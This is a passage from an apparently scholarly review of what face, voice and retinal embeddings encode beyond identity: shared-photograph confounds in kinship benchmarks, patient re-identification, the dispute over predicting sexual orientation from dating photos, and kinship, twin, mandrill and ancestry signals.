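Both KinFaceW collections contain equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, which allows a rough estimate of how common the flaw is. Suppose that a fraction f of the related pairs come from the same photograph, that no unrelated pairs do, and that the classifier uses no other cue. At best, it gets every unrelated pair and a fraction f of the related pairs right, so its accuracy cannot exceed (1 + f)/2. This means f must be at least 80% to reach 90.2% accuracy on KinFaceW-II and at least 54% to reach 76.8% on KinFaceW-I.

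Both faces of a related pair in KinFaceW-II come from one photograph, so the first figure is expected. The datasets' creators described KinFaceW-I as containing pairs from different photographs, which does not fit an estimate of 54%. Either many of those pairs share a photograph, as Bordallo Lopez and colleagues believe, or the classifier was responding to something else that relatives have in common.

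The people in a school or team photograph probably resemble one another in ancestry, age and dress more than people from two unrelated photographs do. The counterexamples in the training data came from swapping faces at random between photographs, so the classifier could have learned these similarities along with lighting and camera noise. Dawson and colleagues consider it unable to detect many confounds of this kind, but their training data does not seem to rule them out. If ancestry did contribute, the kinship scores would still be suspect, because a system can also raise its score by detecting shared ancestry when the test pairs relatives with random strangers, but less of the problem would come from the photographs themselves.

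Dawson and colleagues conclude that deep networks built to verify kinship probably rely mainly on detecting whether two faces come from the same photograph. Their experiment shows that a network could reach a typical score this way, so the published scores are poor evidence of kinship detection. Whether the published networks actually did this is still untested, and finding out would require running them on related pairs from separate photographs to see whether their accuracy collapses. The argument is much weaker for Families in the Wild, by far the largest of the five collections, where the average kinship method scored almost nine points higher than the same-photo classifier.

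### The shared photograph as an untrained capability

The result that undermines the kinship tests also shows that VGG-M-Face encodes information about which photograph a face came from, although nobody trained it to do so. By the variance argument, identity training should even discourage this, since two photographs of one person usually differ in lighting, background and camera. The frozen features still contained enough of this information for an AUC of 0.98.

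Photographic detail seems to survive in compact embeddings as well as in very wide layers like the one Dawson and colleagues read. In their experiment on shared photographs, Song and Shmatikov used the last layer before the classifier, which has only 64 numbers. Their network learned to identify about 2,000 people from head crops taken from public Flickr albums, and it named the right person in 77.34% of cases. A probe on its embeddings was right about shared photographs in 87.95% of cases, against a baseline of 68.50%.

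The probe in their experiment could have answered correctly without detecting any trace of the photograph, by learning which pairs of people often appear together. The network could only name people it had been trained on, so the same people presumably appeared in both the probe's training and test data, and friends who share an album tend to be photographed together repeatedly. This is less of a concern for Dawson and colleagues, who divided their data by photograph and mostly used pictures of unconnected groups.

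Song and Shmatikov also tried to remove the information. When they trained the encoder against a network that guessed whether two heads came from the same photograph, the probe's accuracy fell to 69.96%, close to the baseline. Identification accuracy also fell, from 77.34% to 52.02%. A second method, which limits how much information about the attribute an embedding can hold, left the probe's accuracy at 82.02% and reduced identification accuracy to 29.64%. The features that reveal a shared photograph may therefore overlap with those that identify a face, although a badly tuned removal method could also reduce identification accuracy.

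A score of 90.2% on KinFaceW-II is good evidence that a system can detect when two faces come from the same photograph. By Harding and Sharadin's non-coincidence test, it is not evidence that the system can detect kinship, just as sorting vases by condition is not evidence that someone can spot forgeries. The ability to detect a shared photograph matters for privacy, because someone who obtained only the embeddings of a photo collection might be able to work out who had been together.

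Both experiments used a trained probe, and neither tested whether faces from the same photograph also have higher plain cosine similarity. If they do, a shared photograph would also raise zero-shot kinship scores, and avoiding probes would not remove the confound.

### Near-identical images of the same eye

In medical imaging, the corresponding problem is near-duplicate images in the database. Nebbia and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 that features from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many purposes, can be used to re-identify patients. Vargas Quiros and colleagues, whose retinal encoder was discussed above, describe one of the experiments. Given a retinal photograph, a model ranked another image of the same patient first in 82.3% of searches. The test included about 180 patients, so guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

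Those patients had an average of 21.7 images each. Engelmann, Wagner, Zhou and Keane replied in the same journal in 2026 that near-identical images explain the result. If a clinic takes two pictures of an eye within a minute, and one is the query while the other is in the database, the search only has to find a near copy. Comparing raw pixels might work just as well. A high score would then be weak evidence that someone could match an anonymous scan to a named scan from another occasion or another hospital, which is what worries privacy researchers.

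Vargas Quiros and colleagues checked whether this objection applied to their own encoder. They counted images as near-duplicates if they showed the same region of the retina and came from the same visit and the same type of camera, and they kept only the last image in each group. In the Rotterdam Study, the encoder ranked the correct eye first in 99.7% of searches both before and after the removal. The rate fell from 97.5% to 97.2% in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and from 98.3% to 97.6% in AREDS, an American study of age-related eye disease. AREDS is the most demanding check because removing near-duplicates there cut the average number of images per eye from 8.8 to 4.7, while UK Biobank had hardly any to remove.

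Retinal photographs can therefore identify people without near copies. This does not settle the original argument, because Vargas Quiros and colleagues trained their encoder to recognise eyes, whereas Nebbia and colleagues were concerned with what foundation models reveal. The 82.3% figure is also not a clean measure of an untrained capability because, according to Vargas Quiros and colleagues, it comes from a foundation model that had been fine-tuned to search retinal photographs.

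Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Eye-dentity*, studied frozen foundation models on optical coherence tomography, which scans the retina in cross-section. The models' features re-identified people at a rate of 78%, but performance was near chance when the scans came from different devices. A sceptic could conclude that the features had captured the circumstances of the scan rather than the eye. Alternatively, the features may contain information about the eye, but a change of device moves the embedding further than a change of person does. A nearest-neighbour search would fail in both cases. A probe trained on people scanned on several devices could distinguish the two explanations, because it could learn to ignore the directions in which devices differ.

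AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* reports on a March 2026 commentary about medical foundation models by Rui Santos and colleagues. They accept that these models may retain biometric and demographic information but argue that several factors limit how far anyone can use it to re-identify patients.

### Sexual orientation and dating photographs

The most heated of these disputes concerns a study that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published in 2018. They collected 35,326 photographs from an American dating website, where users had stated whether they were looking for men or women, and passed them through VGG-Face, an existing face recognition network. They then trained a simple regression to predict from the resulting vectors whether a person was gay or straight. Given photographs of one gay and one straight person, the regression correctly identified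 the gay one in 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women, while human judges did little better than guessing. With five photographs per person, the regression's accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women.

In *Author Note*, a collection of replies to their critics, Kosinski and Wang present this as a warning about face recognition in general. They argue that the vectors such software produces already contain information about sexual orientation, and that anyone who has the vectors can extract it relatively easily. They also reported that gay men's faces were on average slightly more feminine than straight men's, with narrower jaws and longer noses, and that lesbians' faces were slightly more masculine. They noted that this is consistent with a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormone levels before birth.

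*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, argues instead that the classifier was detecting grooming, style and the way people photograph themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women, and gay men wore glasses more often than straight men and liked how they looked in them. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than same-sex-attracted men to have a beard or moustache, and 75% more likely among those under 31, an age group common on dating sites.

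These differences are enough to make fairly good guesses. If one of two women is a lesbian and the other is straight, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight is right 63% of the time, with a coin flip if both or neither wear it. Six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the 71% that Wang and Kosinski obtained from a single photograph. Guessing from height, a physical trait, was right only 51% of the time.

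Equal accuracy does not prove that two systems use the same cues, which limits this comparison as it does the one between the same-photo classifier and published kinship methods. For example, a photograph does not directly show whether a woman works outdoors. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also give no comparable figure for men, on whom the original classifier performed better.

Their explanation of the differences in face shape is more speculative. They suggest that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below the face, which makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. If so, straight men's apparently masculine features would partly be an effect of perspective. They inferred the angles from averaged faces in which, for instance, straight men's nostrils were more visible, and did not measure them in individual photographs.

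Kosinski and Wang reply that VGG-Face was trained to recognise the same person across different images, so it should mainly represent fixed facial features. The probes that recovered hats and glasses from face embeddings are evidence against this argument, which is the discard view from the previous section. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite similar results for VGG-Face itself. Tom White trained two classifiers on VGG-Face's output. One distinguished happy from neutral expressions in 92% of cases, and the other identified faces turned to the right with no errors on 576 test images.

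They also reply that the classifier did about as well on Facebook profile pictures as on dating photographs. The critics answer that people choose both kinds of picture themselves. They point to an early study of social media pictures, in which participants identified gay men with about 58% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers used Facebook pictures that the men's friends had posted.

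Kosinski and Wang's best evidence that face shape matters is that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women. An outline contains no make-up or glasses, but it changes with the camera angle and possibly with a beard, so this result narrows the possibilities without excluding the style explanation. Agreement with the hormone theory is also weak evidence that face shape matters, because the selfie explanation predicts some of the same differences.

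Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) is one of two replications by other teams that Kosinski and Wang name. Leuner used 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. A deep network predicted sexual orientation with 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women, and a model using measurements of face shape reached 62% and 72%. Another model could predict orientation from faces so heavily blurred that little remained except brightness and the main colours. The replication confirms that dating photographs contain information about orientation, but the result with blurred images suggests that at least some of it does not come from the details of facial anatomy. Women were also easier to classify than men, the reverse of the original result. This reversal would be unexpected if the models relied on stable anatomical differences, although the two studies differed in their samples and methods.

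There is also an unresolved complaint about the original data. Gelman's blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* describes an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski had made public. After the analysts reshuffled the records and repeated the published selection procedure, every AUC was below 0.57, compared with the published 0.81 and 0.71. Gelman had not checked their work. The public files also differed from the original data, because Wang and Kosinski had added noise and reordered the face vectors to protect people's anonymity. A mistake that matched people with the wrong vectors could also produce AUCs this close to chance. Leuner's results on independent photographs make it unlikely that the real signal is as weak as the reanalysis suggests.

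Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, reject the assumption in such studies that there is a purely biological signal of orientation to measure, since people signal and perceive orientation within a social setting. On this view, a classifier trained on a dating site has learned how openly gay and straight Americans present themselves to potential partners, and anyone who treats the setting as noise misunderstands what the classifier detected.

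Kosinski and Wang say that face recognition algorithms can also infer political views. The same doubt applies, because haircuts, glasses and poses may differ between political camps. Photographs taken with fixed lighting, angle and expression, and without make-up or glasses, would remove most of the cues the critics list. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that people's accuracy in judging sexual orientation drops to chance with such photographs, while Kosinski and Wang say that it is no lower than with dating photographs.

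### What flawed data can and cannot account for

Kosinski and Wang also argue that even if grooming accounts for the whole difference, the threat to privacy remains, because many people make these choices unconsciously and would have to change how they live to hide them. The shared-photograph cue disappears when a kinship classifier is applied to two pictures taken separately. But people who tend to wear glasses will often wear them in new pictures too, so a classifier that depends on glasses may keep working, at least among people with similar customs. The sceptics' argument therefore defeats the claim that the encoder detects kinship, but in the case of grooming it defeats only the claim that the encoder detects something fixed in the face.

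Both arguments assume that the embedding retained information that was not needed for identifying people. A probe can use lighting, a smile or eyeshadow only if some trace of it remains after identity training. Sceptics about particular attributes therefore usually have to accept the overlearning view, whether or not they say so, and their experiments are some of the better evidence for it.

Bad data can also hide an ability. Before their final evaluation, Vargas Quiros and colleagues had an expert examine the images that their encoder flagged as suspicious. The expert confirmed that 363 images in the Rotterdam Study's evaluation set, about 0.6% of the total, were filed under the wrong eye. Left in place, these images would have made correct matches look like errors. Kosinski and Wang similarly argue that if some users misstated their orientation on their dating profiles, correcting the labels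 would probably raise the classifier's accuracy.

The main kinship result that shared photographs don't explain is on Families in the Wild, where the best published method reached 74.9%, about 16 points more than the same-photo classifier. Differences in age and ancestry between related and unrelated pairs might account for part of the gap, but measuring how much would require tests on cleaner data that control for these differences. Shared photographs also can't explain why ReDimNet confuses relatives' voices more often than strangers' voices, though relatives may have been recorded with the same microphone or in the same room.

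## Kinship in face and voice embeddings

ReDimNet's errors suggest that an encoder trained only on identity can also encode kinship. The strength of this effect is easier to judge for voices than for faces, because Mishra and Kinnunen matched their unrelated voice pairs to the related ones.

### Relatives' voices

Mishra and Kinnunen started from KAN-AV, a collection of 28,003 YouTube recordings of 970 public figures, with family ties taken from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. They kept only English recordings with good sound and a single speaker, and removed everyone who appears in VoxCeleb, the speech collection used to train their encoders. This left 6,056 recordings of 592 people, 305 of whom belonged to 118 families. They put each family entirely into the training, validation or test set. Earlier studies of KAN-AV had trained and tested on the same relatives, recorded at different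 ages, so a system could succeed by memorising particular families.

For each related pair, they drew ten unrelated pairs with the same combination of genders and the same age gap. Without this step, a thirty-year age gap alone would suggest a parent and child. They then tested whether differences in age, noise, clarity or amount of speech could separate related from unrelated pairs, and found EERs close to 50%, which is about chance.

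The most informative test uses strict-kin pairs, which are recordings of two members of one family. The table gives EERs in per cent. In the first three columns, the score is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The last column adds the best model trained on families.

| Pairs | ReDimNet | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM-ECAPA | ReDimNet, trained on families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisters | 22.1 | 22.8 | 27.9 | 17.6 |
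| Brothers | 25.6 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 26.3 |
| Father and son | 31.1 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 33.8 |
| Brother and sister | 32.8 | 33.4 | 52.4 | 36.3 |
| Mother and daughter | 34.0 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 35.7 |
| Mother and son | 38.7 | 42.5 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| Father and daughter | 48.0 | 47.0 | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| All strict-kin pairs | 39.7 | 38.4 | 49.3 | 32.0 |
| All, with same-speaker pairs added | 20.8 | 21.0 | 28.2 | 18.6 |

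ReDimNet's cosine score separates sisters from unrelated women fairly well, but it is almost useless for fathers and daughters, who differ in both gender and generation. Its EER for all strict-kin pairs, 39.7%, is worse than its EER for six of the seven relations, probably because a single threshold has to serve every combination of genders. If two unrelated women usually score higher than a brother and sister, no threshold can classify both pairs correctly. The figures for each relation avoid this problem because they compare sisters only with unrelated pairs of women, brothers only with unrelated pairs of men, and so on. WavLM-ECAPA is at chance over all strict-kin pairs, but its 27.9% EER for sisters shows that its embeddings contain some information about kinship.

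The figures for single relations are reported more precisely than the data support. The test set had about 35 families. If they had a proportional share of the 247 family ties in the data, each relation was tested on roughly ten pairs of people. A few distinctive families could therefore explain why WavLM-ECAPA does much better than the other two encoders on mothers and sons.

The controls also do not rule out accent or room acoustics as explanations. The unrelated pairs were not matched for accent, so a father and son from Scotland may be compared with a Scot and a Texan. The noise checks measure how much two recordings differ in quality, so they might miss an echo shared by two relatives interviewed in the same room. The results therefore show that speaker embeddings carry information about family membership, but not that it comes from inherited anatomy.

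### Why relatedness helps one task and harms the other

Speaker verification and kinship verification can use the same similarity score, but they treat relatives differently. A speaker verification system should accept two recordings only if they are of the same person, so it should reject recordings of two sisters, while a kinship verification system should accept them.

Suppose two recordings of the same person typically have a similarity score of 0.7, recordings of two relatives 0.3, and recordings of two strangers 0.1. A speaker verification system might use a threshold of 0.5, and a kinship system a threshold of 0.2. If relatives sounded more alike and typically scored 0.4, more pairs of relatives would score above 0.5, and the verification system would mistake them for the same person more often. Fewer would score below 0.2, so the kinship system would miss fewer relatives.

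Mishra and Kinnunen found that all three encoders did worse at speaker verification when tested on relatives instead of strangers. The equal error rate (EER) rose from 5.26% to 9.83% for ReDimNet, from 7.35% to 13.02% for ECAPA-TDNN, and from 17.45% to 21.36% for WavLM-ECAPA. Pairs of sisters and pairs of brothers were harder to tell apart than brother-sister pairs.

A kinship test can formally count two recordings of one person as a positive pair, since both come from the same family. Including these pairs makes the result look much better but gives little evidence about kinship, because the encoder was trained to match recordings of the same speaker. WavLM-ECAPA has an EER of 28.2% with same-speaker pairs and 49.3% without them.

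### What training on families adds

Mishra and Kinnunen also trained small models on top of the frozen embeddings, much as a researcher trains a probe. A network with three fully connected layers made matters worse, raising ReDimNet's strict-kin EER from 39.7% to 44.2%, probably because it overfitted the small number of families. A simpler model worked better. It replaces each embedding e with

z = We + b

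where W is a matrix and b is a vector, and its training penalises W for departing from the identity matrix, which would leave the embedding unchanged. This reduced the EER to 37.2%, or 36.6% when they trained it only on strict-kin pairs.

The largest gain came from applying a matrix to only the older speaker's embedding, which lowered the EER to 32.8%. A matrix applied to one side can learn a systematic change with age. Training separate matrices for pairs of women, pairs of men and mixed pairs lowered the EER to 32.0%, but this further improvement was not statistically significant.

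The fall in overall EER from 39.7% to 32.0% overstates how much better the system became at detecting kinship. The trained version is worse than the plain cosine score for four of the seven relations, and the simple average of the EERs for each relation falls only from 33.2% to 32.3%. Most of the overall gain therefore seems to come from making scores comparable across combinations of genders, so that one threshold suits all of them. The version that adjusts for age but not gender has a slightly better average, 31.1%.

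Age differences hide some of the resemblance between relatives. KAN-AV includes recordings of people at different ages, so it is possible to compare a father at forty with his son at forty. When Mishra and Kinnunen limited the age gap to two years in both related and unrelated pairs, the best model's EER fell from 32.0% to 27.9%. For fathers and sons it fell from 33.8% to 29.5%, and for fathers and daughters from 42.5% to 36.8%.

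### Faces in Families in the Wild

For faces, the standard benchmark is Families in the Wild, which Robinson, Shao and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Families in the Wild (FIW)*. It contains 30,725 faces cropped from photographs of 1,000 families. They tested VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities, by compressing its 4,096 numbers per face to 100 and computing the cosine similarity of each pair of faces. They split the data into five parts, with no family in more than one. The average accuracy in telling related pairs from unrelated ones was 66.9%, compared with about 57% for two older methods based on hand-designed image features and 50% for guessing.

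They then trained one layer of VGG-Face on family labels with a triplet loss, using relatives as the matching pairs. Accuracy rose to 71.0%. Shadrikov made the same comparison with ArcFace in a 2020 competition, training the whole network to classify faces by family. The table shows the accuracies from both experiments in per cent.

| Relation | VGG-Face, off the shelf | VGG-Face, fine-tuned | ArcFace, off the shelf | ArcFace, fine-tuned |
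|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisters | 70.8 | 72.5 | 72 | 80 |
| Brothers | 71.5 | 73.0 | 69 | 80 |
| Brother and sister | 73.2 | 74.4 | 70 | 77 |
| Mother and daughter | 66.2 | 68.4 | 73 | 78 |
| Mother and son | 64.0 | 69.4 | 69 | 74 |
| Father and daughter | 64.4 | 69.4 | 67 | 75 |
| Father and son | 63.4 | 68.2 | 71 | 81 |
| Grandmother and granddaughter | 66.2 | 72.4 | 65 | 76 |
| Grandmother and grandson | 63.5 | 68.3 | 51 | 58 |
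| Grandfather and granddaughter | 64.4 | 72.9 | 62 | 78 |
| Grandfather and grandson | 68.6 | 72.3 | 56 | 69 |
| Published average | 66.9 | 71.0 | 70 | 78 |

The table is a poor guide to which encoder carries more information about families, because the two averages weight relations differently and come from different test pairs. Robinson and colleagues gave each of the eleven relations equal weight, while the competition averaged over all pairs, few of which were grandparents and grandchildren. ArcFace, the better face recogniser, has the higher reported average off the shelf, but with equal weights it scores 66%, about the same as VGG-Face.

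The gain from fine-tuning ArcFace is uncertain too, because the threshold changed along with the network. Shadrikov set the threshold for the off-the-shelf encoder to accept 75% of related pairs in a validation set. For the fine-tuned versions, he set it to accept 20% of unrelated pairs, the rule that had worked best of several he tried. Some of the eight-point gain may come from the better rule.

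A badly chosen threshold can hide the signal almost completely. Nguyen, Nguyen and Dao (*Recognizing Families through Images with Pretrained Encoder*, 2020) entered the same competition with another ArcFace network and called a pair related if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.6, which gave an accuracy of 56.3%. In the ArcFace model that Leroy and colleagues measured, two photographs of one person have an average similarity of about 0.71, so a threshold of 0.6 would reject most relatives as well as strangers. Nguyen and colleagues reached 68% to 70% with FaceNet, converting its distances into probabilities before applying a threshold. Their best trained system, which combined FaceNet and VGG-Face, reached 73%.

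The face benchmark also lacks the matching that Mishra and Kinnunen applied to voices. Robinson and colleagues sought families from around the world by searching for groups such as Brazilian politicians and Chinese actors. If the test pairs a Chinese actor with his daughter and then with a random person from another family, ancestry alone is often enough to identify the related pair. Taking relatives' faces from the same photo adds another cue, although the same-photo classifier reached only 58.6% on this collection. Accuracies around 70% are therefore good evidence that face embeddings carry something that relatives share, but they probably overestimate how well the embeddings capture family resemblance itself.

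People averaged 67% on Cornell KinFace, with individual scores between 50% and 90%, according to *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (Robinson, Shao and Fu, 2020). The computer method in the same study scored about four points higher. Machines also outperformed people in a later comparison on Families in the Wild, where telling the judges which relationship to look for made no difference.

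However, machines and people may not respond to the same resemblance. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared similarity ratings from 177 people with scores from ten face recognition networks. The people and networks tended to agree about pairs of photographs showing one person but disagreed strikingly about pairs showing different people. Photographs of two relatives are pairs of the second kind, so a high score from an encoder does not necessarily mean that people would notice a family likeness.

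### What the error rates mean for a search

Kinship benchmarks for faces usually contain about as many related pairs as unrelated ones. In most practical searches relatives are rare, so the same error rates produce mostly false alarms.

ECAPA-TDNN has a strict-kin EER of 38.4%, so at the EER threshold it misses 38.4% of related pairs and wrongly accepts 38.4% of unrelated pairs. Among 1,000 pairs of recordings, 10 of them from relatives, it would find about 6 of the related pairs and wrongly accept about 380 of the unrelated ones. Only 1.6% of the accepted pairs would be relatives, compared with 1% of pairs picked at random.

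Better encoders and easier relations increase the share of accepted pairs that are related, but it stays low. With ReDimNet's 22.1% error rate for sisters, the system would find about 8 of the 10 related pairs and raise about 220 false alarms, so only 3.4% of the accepted pairs would be sisters.

Ranking tolerates more errors, because a person can inspect the top few candidates. In the retrieval part of the 2020 competition, Shadrikov compared 190 people with a gallery of 3,897 face images. Off-the-shelf ArcFace had a top-k score of 53%, and the best fine-tuned version had 60%. The gallery could contain several photographs of several relatives for each person, so chance is higher than with a single target. Some matches may also have succeeded because both faces came from the same family photograph. Shadrikov considered even the improved system too weak for real-world use.

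### Twins

Identical twins share nearly all of their DNA and are usually the most alike of all relatives. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (Sami, Soleymani and colleagues, 2022) used photographs of 2,269 people taken at the annual Twins Days festival between 2010 and 2019. Identical twins made up 1,438 of them, and the rest included fraternal twins, relatives of twins and unrelated visitors. Everyone stood in front of a grey backdrop under even lighting, so background and lighting could not reveal who was related.

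For both FaceNet and a commercial system, the average score of identical twins fell at the low end of the scores for two photographs of one person. Sami and colleagues then took this average as a threshold and compared everyone at the festival with everyone else. In about 5.1 million comparisons, FaceNet scored 924 above the threshold:

| Relationship | Comparisons above the threshold |
|---|---|
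| Identical twins | 868 |
| Fraternal twins | 50 |
| Unrelated | 4 |
| Unknown | 2 |

The threshold was the identical twins' average score, so many twins necessarily exceeded it, but strikingly few unrelated people did. In a separate collection of 5,295 people, mostly students, FaceNet scored 97 of about 28 million comparisons above the threshold, or 3 to 4 in a million. The commercial system was much less selective. At the festival, it scored 962 comparisons above its own threshold, and 199 of those were between unrelated people.

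This is the strongest zero-shot result for any family relation in faces, but it does not extend to ordinary relatives. No parent-child comparison exceeded FaceNet's threshold, even though the collection included some of the twins' family members. The 50 comparisons between fraternal twins could include some identical twins whom the records misclassify. Twins who attend a twins festival may also choose matching hairstyles or glasses, and face embeddings retain information about both.

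Sami and colleagues also fine-tuned FaceNet to separate identical twins from unrelated look-alikes, and the fine-tuned network reached an AUC of 0.98. It learned from twin labels, so its score does not measure what a network learns from identity training alone.

Face recognition systems can tell identical twins apart even when their embeddings are close. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* summarizes experiments from 2011 to 2014 as showing that commercial systems could not do this, but reports that a newer deep network does it better than people. Sami and colleagues cite a 2011 test in which one system had an equal error rate of 1% on twins under ideal conditions, though it did worse when lighting or expression varied.

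The body part matters as well, because family resemblance can appear in an identity score only if the trait being measured runs in families. In a study of twins' faces, fingerprints and irises that Sami and colleagues review, iris recognition worked as well for identical twins as for anyone else, while face recognition made significantly more errors with identical twins.

### Mandrills with the same father

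Photographs of mandrills, large monkeys from Central Africa, avoid several problems of human photographs, such as hairstyles, glasses and shared family albums. In *Same father, same face*, Charpentier, Harté and colleagues (2020) used deep learning for face recognition to measure how alike wild mandrills look. Facial resemblance increased with genetic relatedness. Half-sisters with the same father also looked more alike than half-sisters with the same mother, although both kinds share about a quarter of their genes through the common parent.

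Charpentier, Poirotte and colleagues (2022), in *Mandrill mothers associate with infants who look like their own offspring*, extended this result to infants. They retrained VGG-Face to recognise individual mandrills from about 12,000 photographs, treating the same animal at different stages of life as separate classes. The retrained network identified faces with 93.4% accuracy. They then took 4,096 numbers per face and used pairs of photographs to learn how much weight to give each number when judging whether two photographs showed the same animal. Neither step used labels for family relationships.

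The researchers applied this distance to 204 photographs of 80 infants who were not in the training data. Genetic tests had identified the fathers of 32 infants. For the other 48, the researchers recorded which male was dominant at conception, because the dominant male fathers 60% to 70% of infants.

Infants with the same father were 0.67 units closer in the embedding than infants conceived under different dominant males, after adjusting for age and sex. Infants with the same mother were no closer than infants with different mothers. Age mattered more than kinship, since each standard deviation of age difference added 1.18 units to the distance.

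The effect is clear on average but weak for single pairs. In a subset of 282 pairs, distances averaged about 13, with a standard deviation of about 2. If distances are roughly normal with that spread, two infants with the same father would be closer than an unrelated pair about 60% of the time, for an AUC of about 0.6. This makes the mandrill result roughly comparable to the weaker results for human voices.

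The date of the photographs is a possible confound. Infants with the same father are often born in the same season, so researchers may have photographed them with the same camera and in similar light, whereas infants with the same mother are usually born at least a year apart. The data on dominant males offer a partial check. If a dominant male fathers 60% to 70% of infants, two infants conceived during his dominance are both his in about 36% to 49% of cases. Such pairs should be closer by about 0.24 to 0.33 units on average if only true half-siblings look alike, and by nearly the full 0.67 if the period alone explains the resemblance. The observed figure was 0.24, which favours kinship as the explanation.

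*Same father, same face* interprets the extra resemblance on the father's side as the product of natural selection for faces that help relatives recognise one another. Charpentier and colleagues mention genomic imprinting, in which a gene's effect depends on which parent it came from, as a possible mechanism. The difference between the two kinds of half-sister shows that distance in a face embedding does not directly measure genetic relatedness. Infants did not resemble their fathers by this method, presumably because adult males look so different from infants. Age and sex differences seem to have a similar effect on the voices of human fathers and daughters.

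### Unrelated look-alikes

Experiments usually test whether people known to be related have close embeddings. In *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities*, Joshi, Rigau and colleagues (2022) instead used face recognition algorithms to define a set of look-alikes from different families, then examined their biology. The look-alikes had similar genotypes but differed in DNA methylation (chemical marks that help regulate genes) and in their microbiomes (the microbes that live in and on the body).

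The finding suggests that face embeddings respond to some features that genes influence, even when the people compared share no recent ancestor. Some false alarms in a kinship test could therefore come from strangers who happen to carry similar variants of genes that affect the face. The 97 high-scoring comparisons of unrelated people in the student collection may include such cases.

People who look alike often share broad ancestry, and people who share ancestry have more similar genotypes. To show that facial genes account for the result, researchers would need to compare each pair of look-alikes with pairs who have equally similar ancestry but do not look alike.

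### How much of the signal is inherited

Relatives' embeddings can match because of shared genes, a shared home, or shared recording conditions. The home could matter a great deal for voices, since children learn their accent and speech habits from the people around them. Relatives may also share hairstyles, diet and sun exposure, which affect their faces. Experiments that only compare relatives with strangers cannot separate these causes.

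Twin studies offer one way to do so. Identical twins share nearly all of their DNA and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, but both usually grow up together. For any number computed from an embedding, let r_MZ be its correlation between identical twins and r_DZ its correlation between fraternal twins of the same sex. The standard estimates of the share of variation due to genes (h²) and to a shared home (c²) are

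h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

c² = 2r_DZ − r_MZ

If the correlations were 0.8 for identical twins and 0.5 for fraternal twins, genes would account for 60% of the variation, the shared home for 20%, and individual experience and measurement error for the remaining 20%. The festival photographs that Sami and colleagues used include both kinds of twins under the same lighting, so they could support a first estimate for faces. The method assumes that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins, so it would overestimate the genetic share if identical twins had matching haircuts more often. Photographs with hair covered and glasses removed would reduce that problem.

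Adopted children would provide a more direct test for voices. Adopted siblings who grow up together share a home and usually an accent but not recent ancestry, while the reverse is true of biological siblings raised apart. Mishra and Kinnunen call for clean recordings of families reading phonetically balanced material, and including adoptive families would allow this comparison.

Full siblings allow a stricter test, because the proportion of DNA they share varies by chance around 50%. Researchers could measure that proportion and check whether siblings who share more DNA have closer embeddings. The siblings in each pair have the same two parents, so differences in ancestry between families could not produce the result, and differences between homes would be unlikely to. The variation is small, with most pairs sharing between about 42% and 58%, so the study would need thousands of siblings,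 each recorded separately on the same equipment.

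## Ancestry in embeddings of faces and medical images

Relatives share recent ancestors, and people from the same part of the world share more distant ones. If embeddings reflect inherited features, the embeddings of strangers with similar backgrounds should also be closer together than those of strangers with different backgrounds. Face embeddings show this pattern, but it is harder to say what it reveals about ancestry, because hardly any of the experiments measured ancestry itself.

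### What the labels measure

Researchers estimate genetic ancestry by comparing a person's DNA with DNA from reference populations, which gives a set of proportions or coordinates rather than a category.

Most datasets record self-reported race or ethnicity instead of ancestry, meaning the box a person ticks on a form. Two brothers with a Nigerian mother and an Irish father have nearly the same ancestry, but one may tick "Black" and the other "mixed". If nobody asked the people in the photographs, annotators choose a category by looking at them, so a probe that does well on these labels has learned to predict the annotators' impressions.

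Skin tone is a physical quantity often used as a substitute for ancestry, but people from southern India and West Africa can have equally dark skin and very different ancestry. Place of birth is another common substitute, but it classifies a man born in Nairobi to Indian parents as East African.

### Higher scores between strangers

The clearest evidence for faces comes from similarity scores between different people, which need no probe. In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) ran five commercial face recognition algorithms on photographs of 333 volunteers who reported their race and gender. For each volunteer, they took the score that only 1% of comparisons with other people exceeded. In all five algorithms, this score was higher when the other people shared the volunteer's race and gender. The comparison covered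 only volunteers who identified as Black or White, because the other groups were too small.

To find out how much of the scoring this explained, they put the average score for every pair of volunteers into a table and used principal component analysis to split it into 333 independent patterns. They then calculated how much of each pattern's variance lay between demographic groups. Group differences accounted for 10% of the total variance on average, ranging from 6% to 14% depending on the algorithm. That 10% includes both race and gender, so the share due to race alone must be smaller.

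An iris recognition algorithm tested on the same volunteers showed no such effect, even though both people and software can tell race from pictures of the area around the eye. The algorithm was a classic hand-designed one that encodes only the fine texture of the iris, which seems to have little to do with ancestry. In a talk on the same experiment, *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020), the team warned that replacing such algorithms with deep networks might introduce race and gender effects into iris recognition too. The retinal encoder discussed earlier suggests that the warning was reasonable, since it is a deep network and its embeddings predicted ethnicity with an AUC of 0.933.

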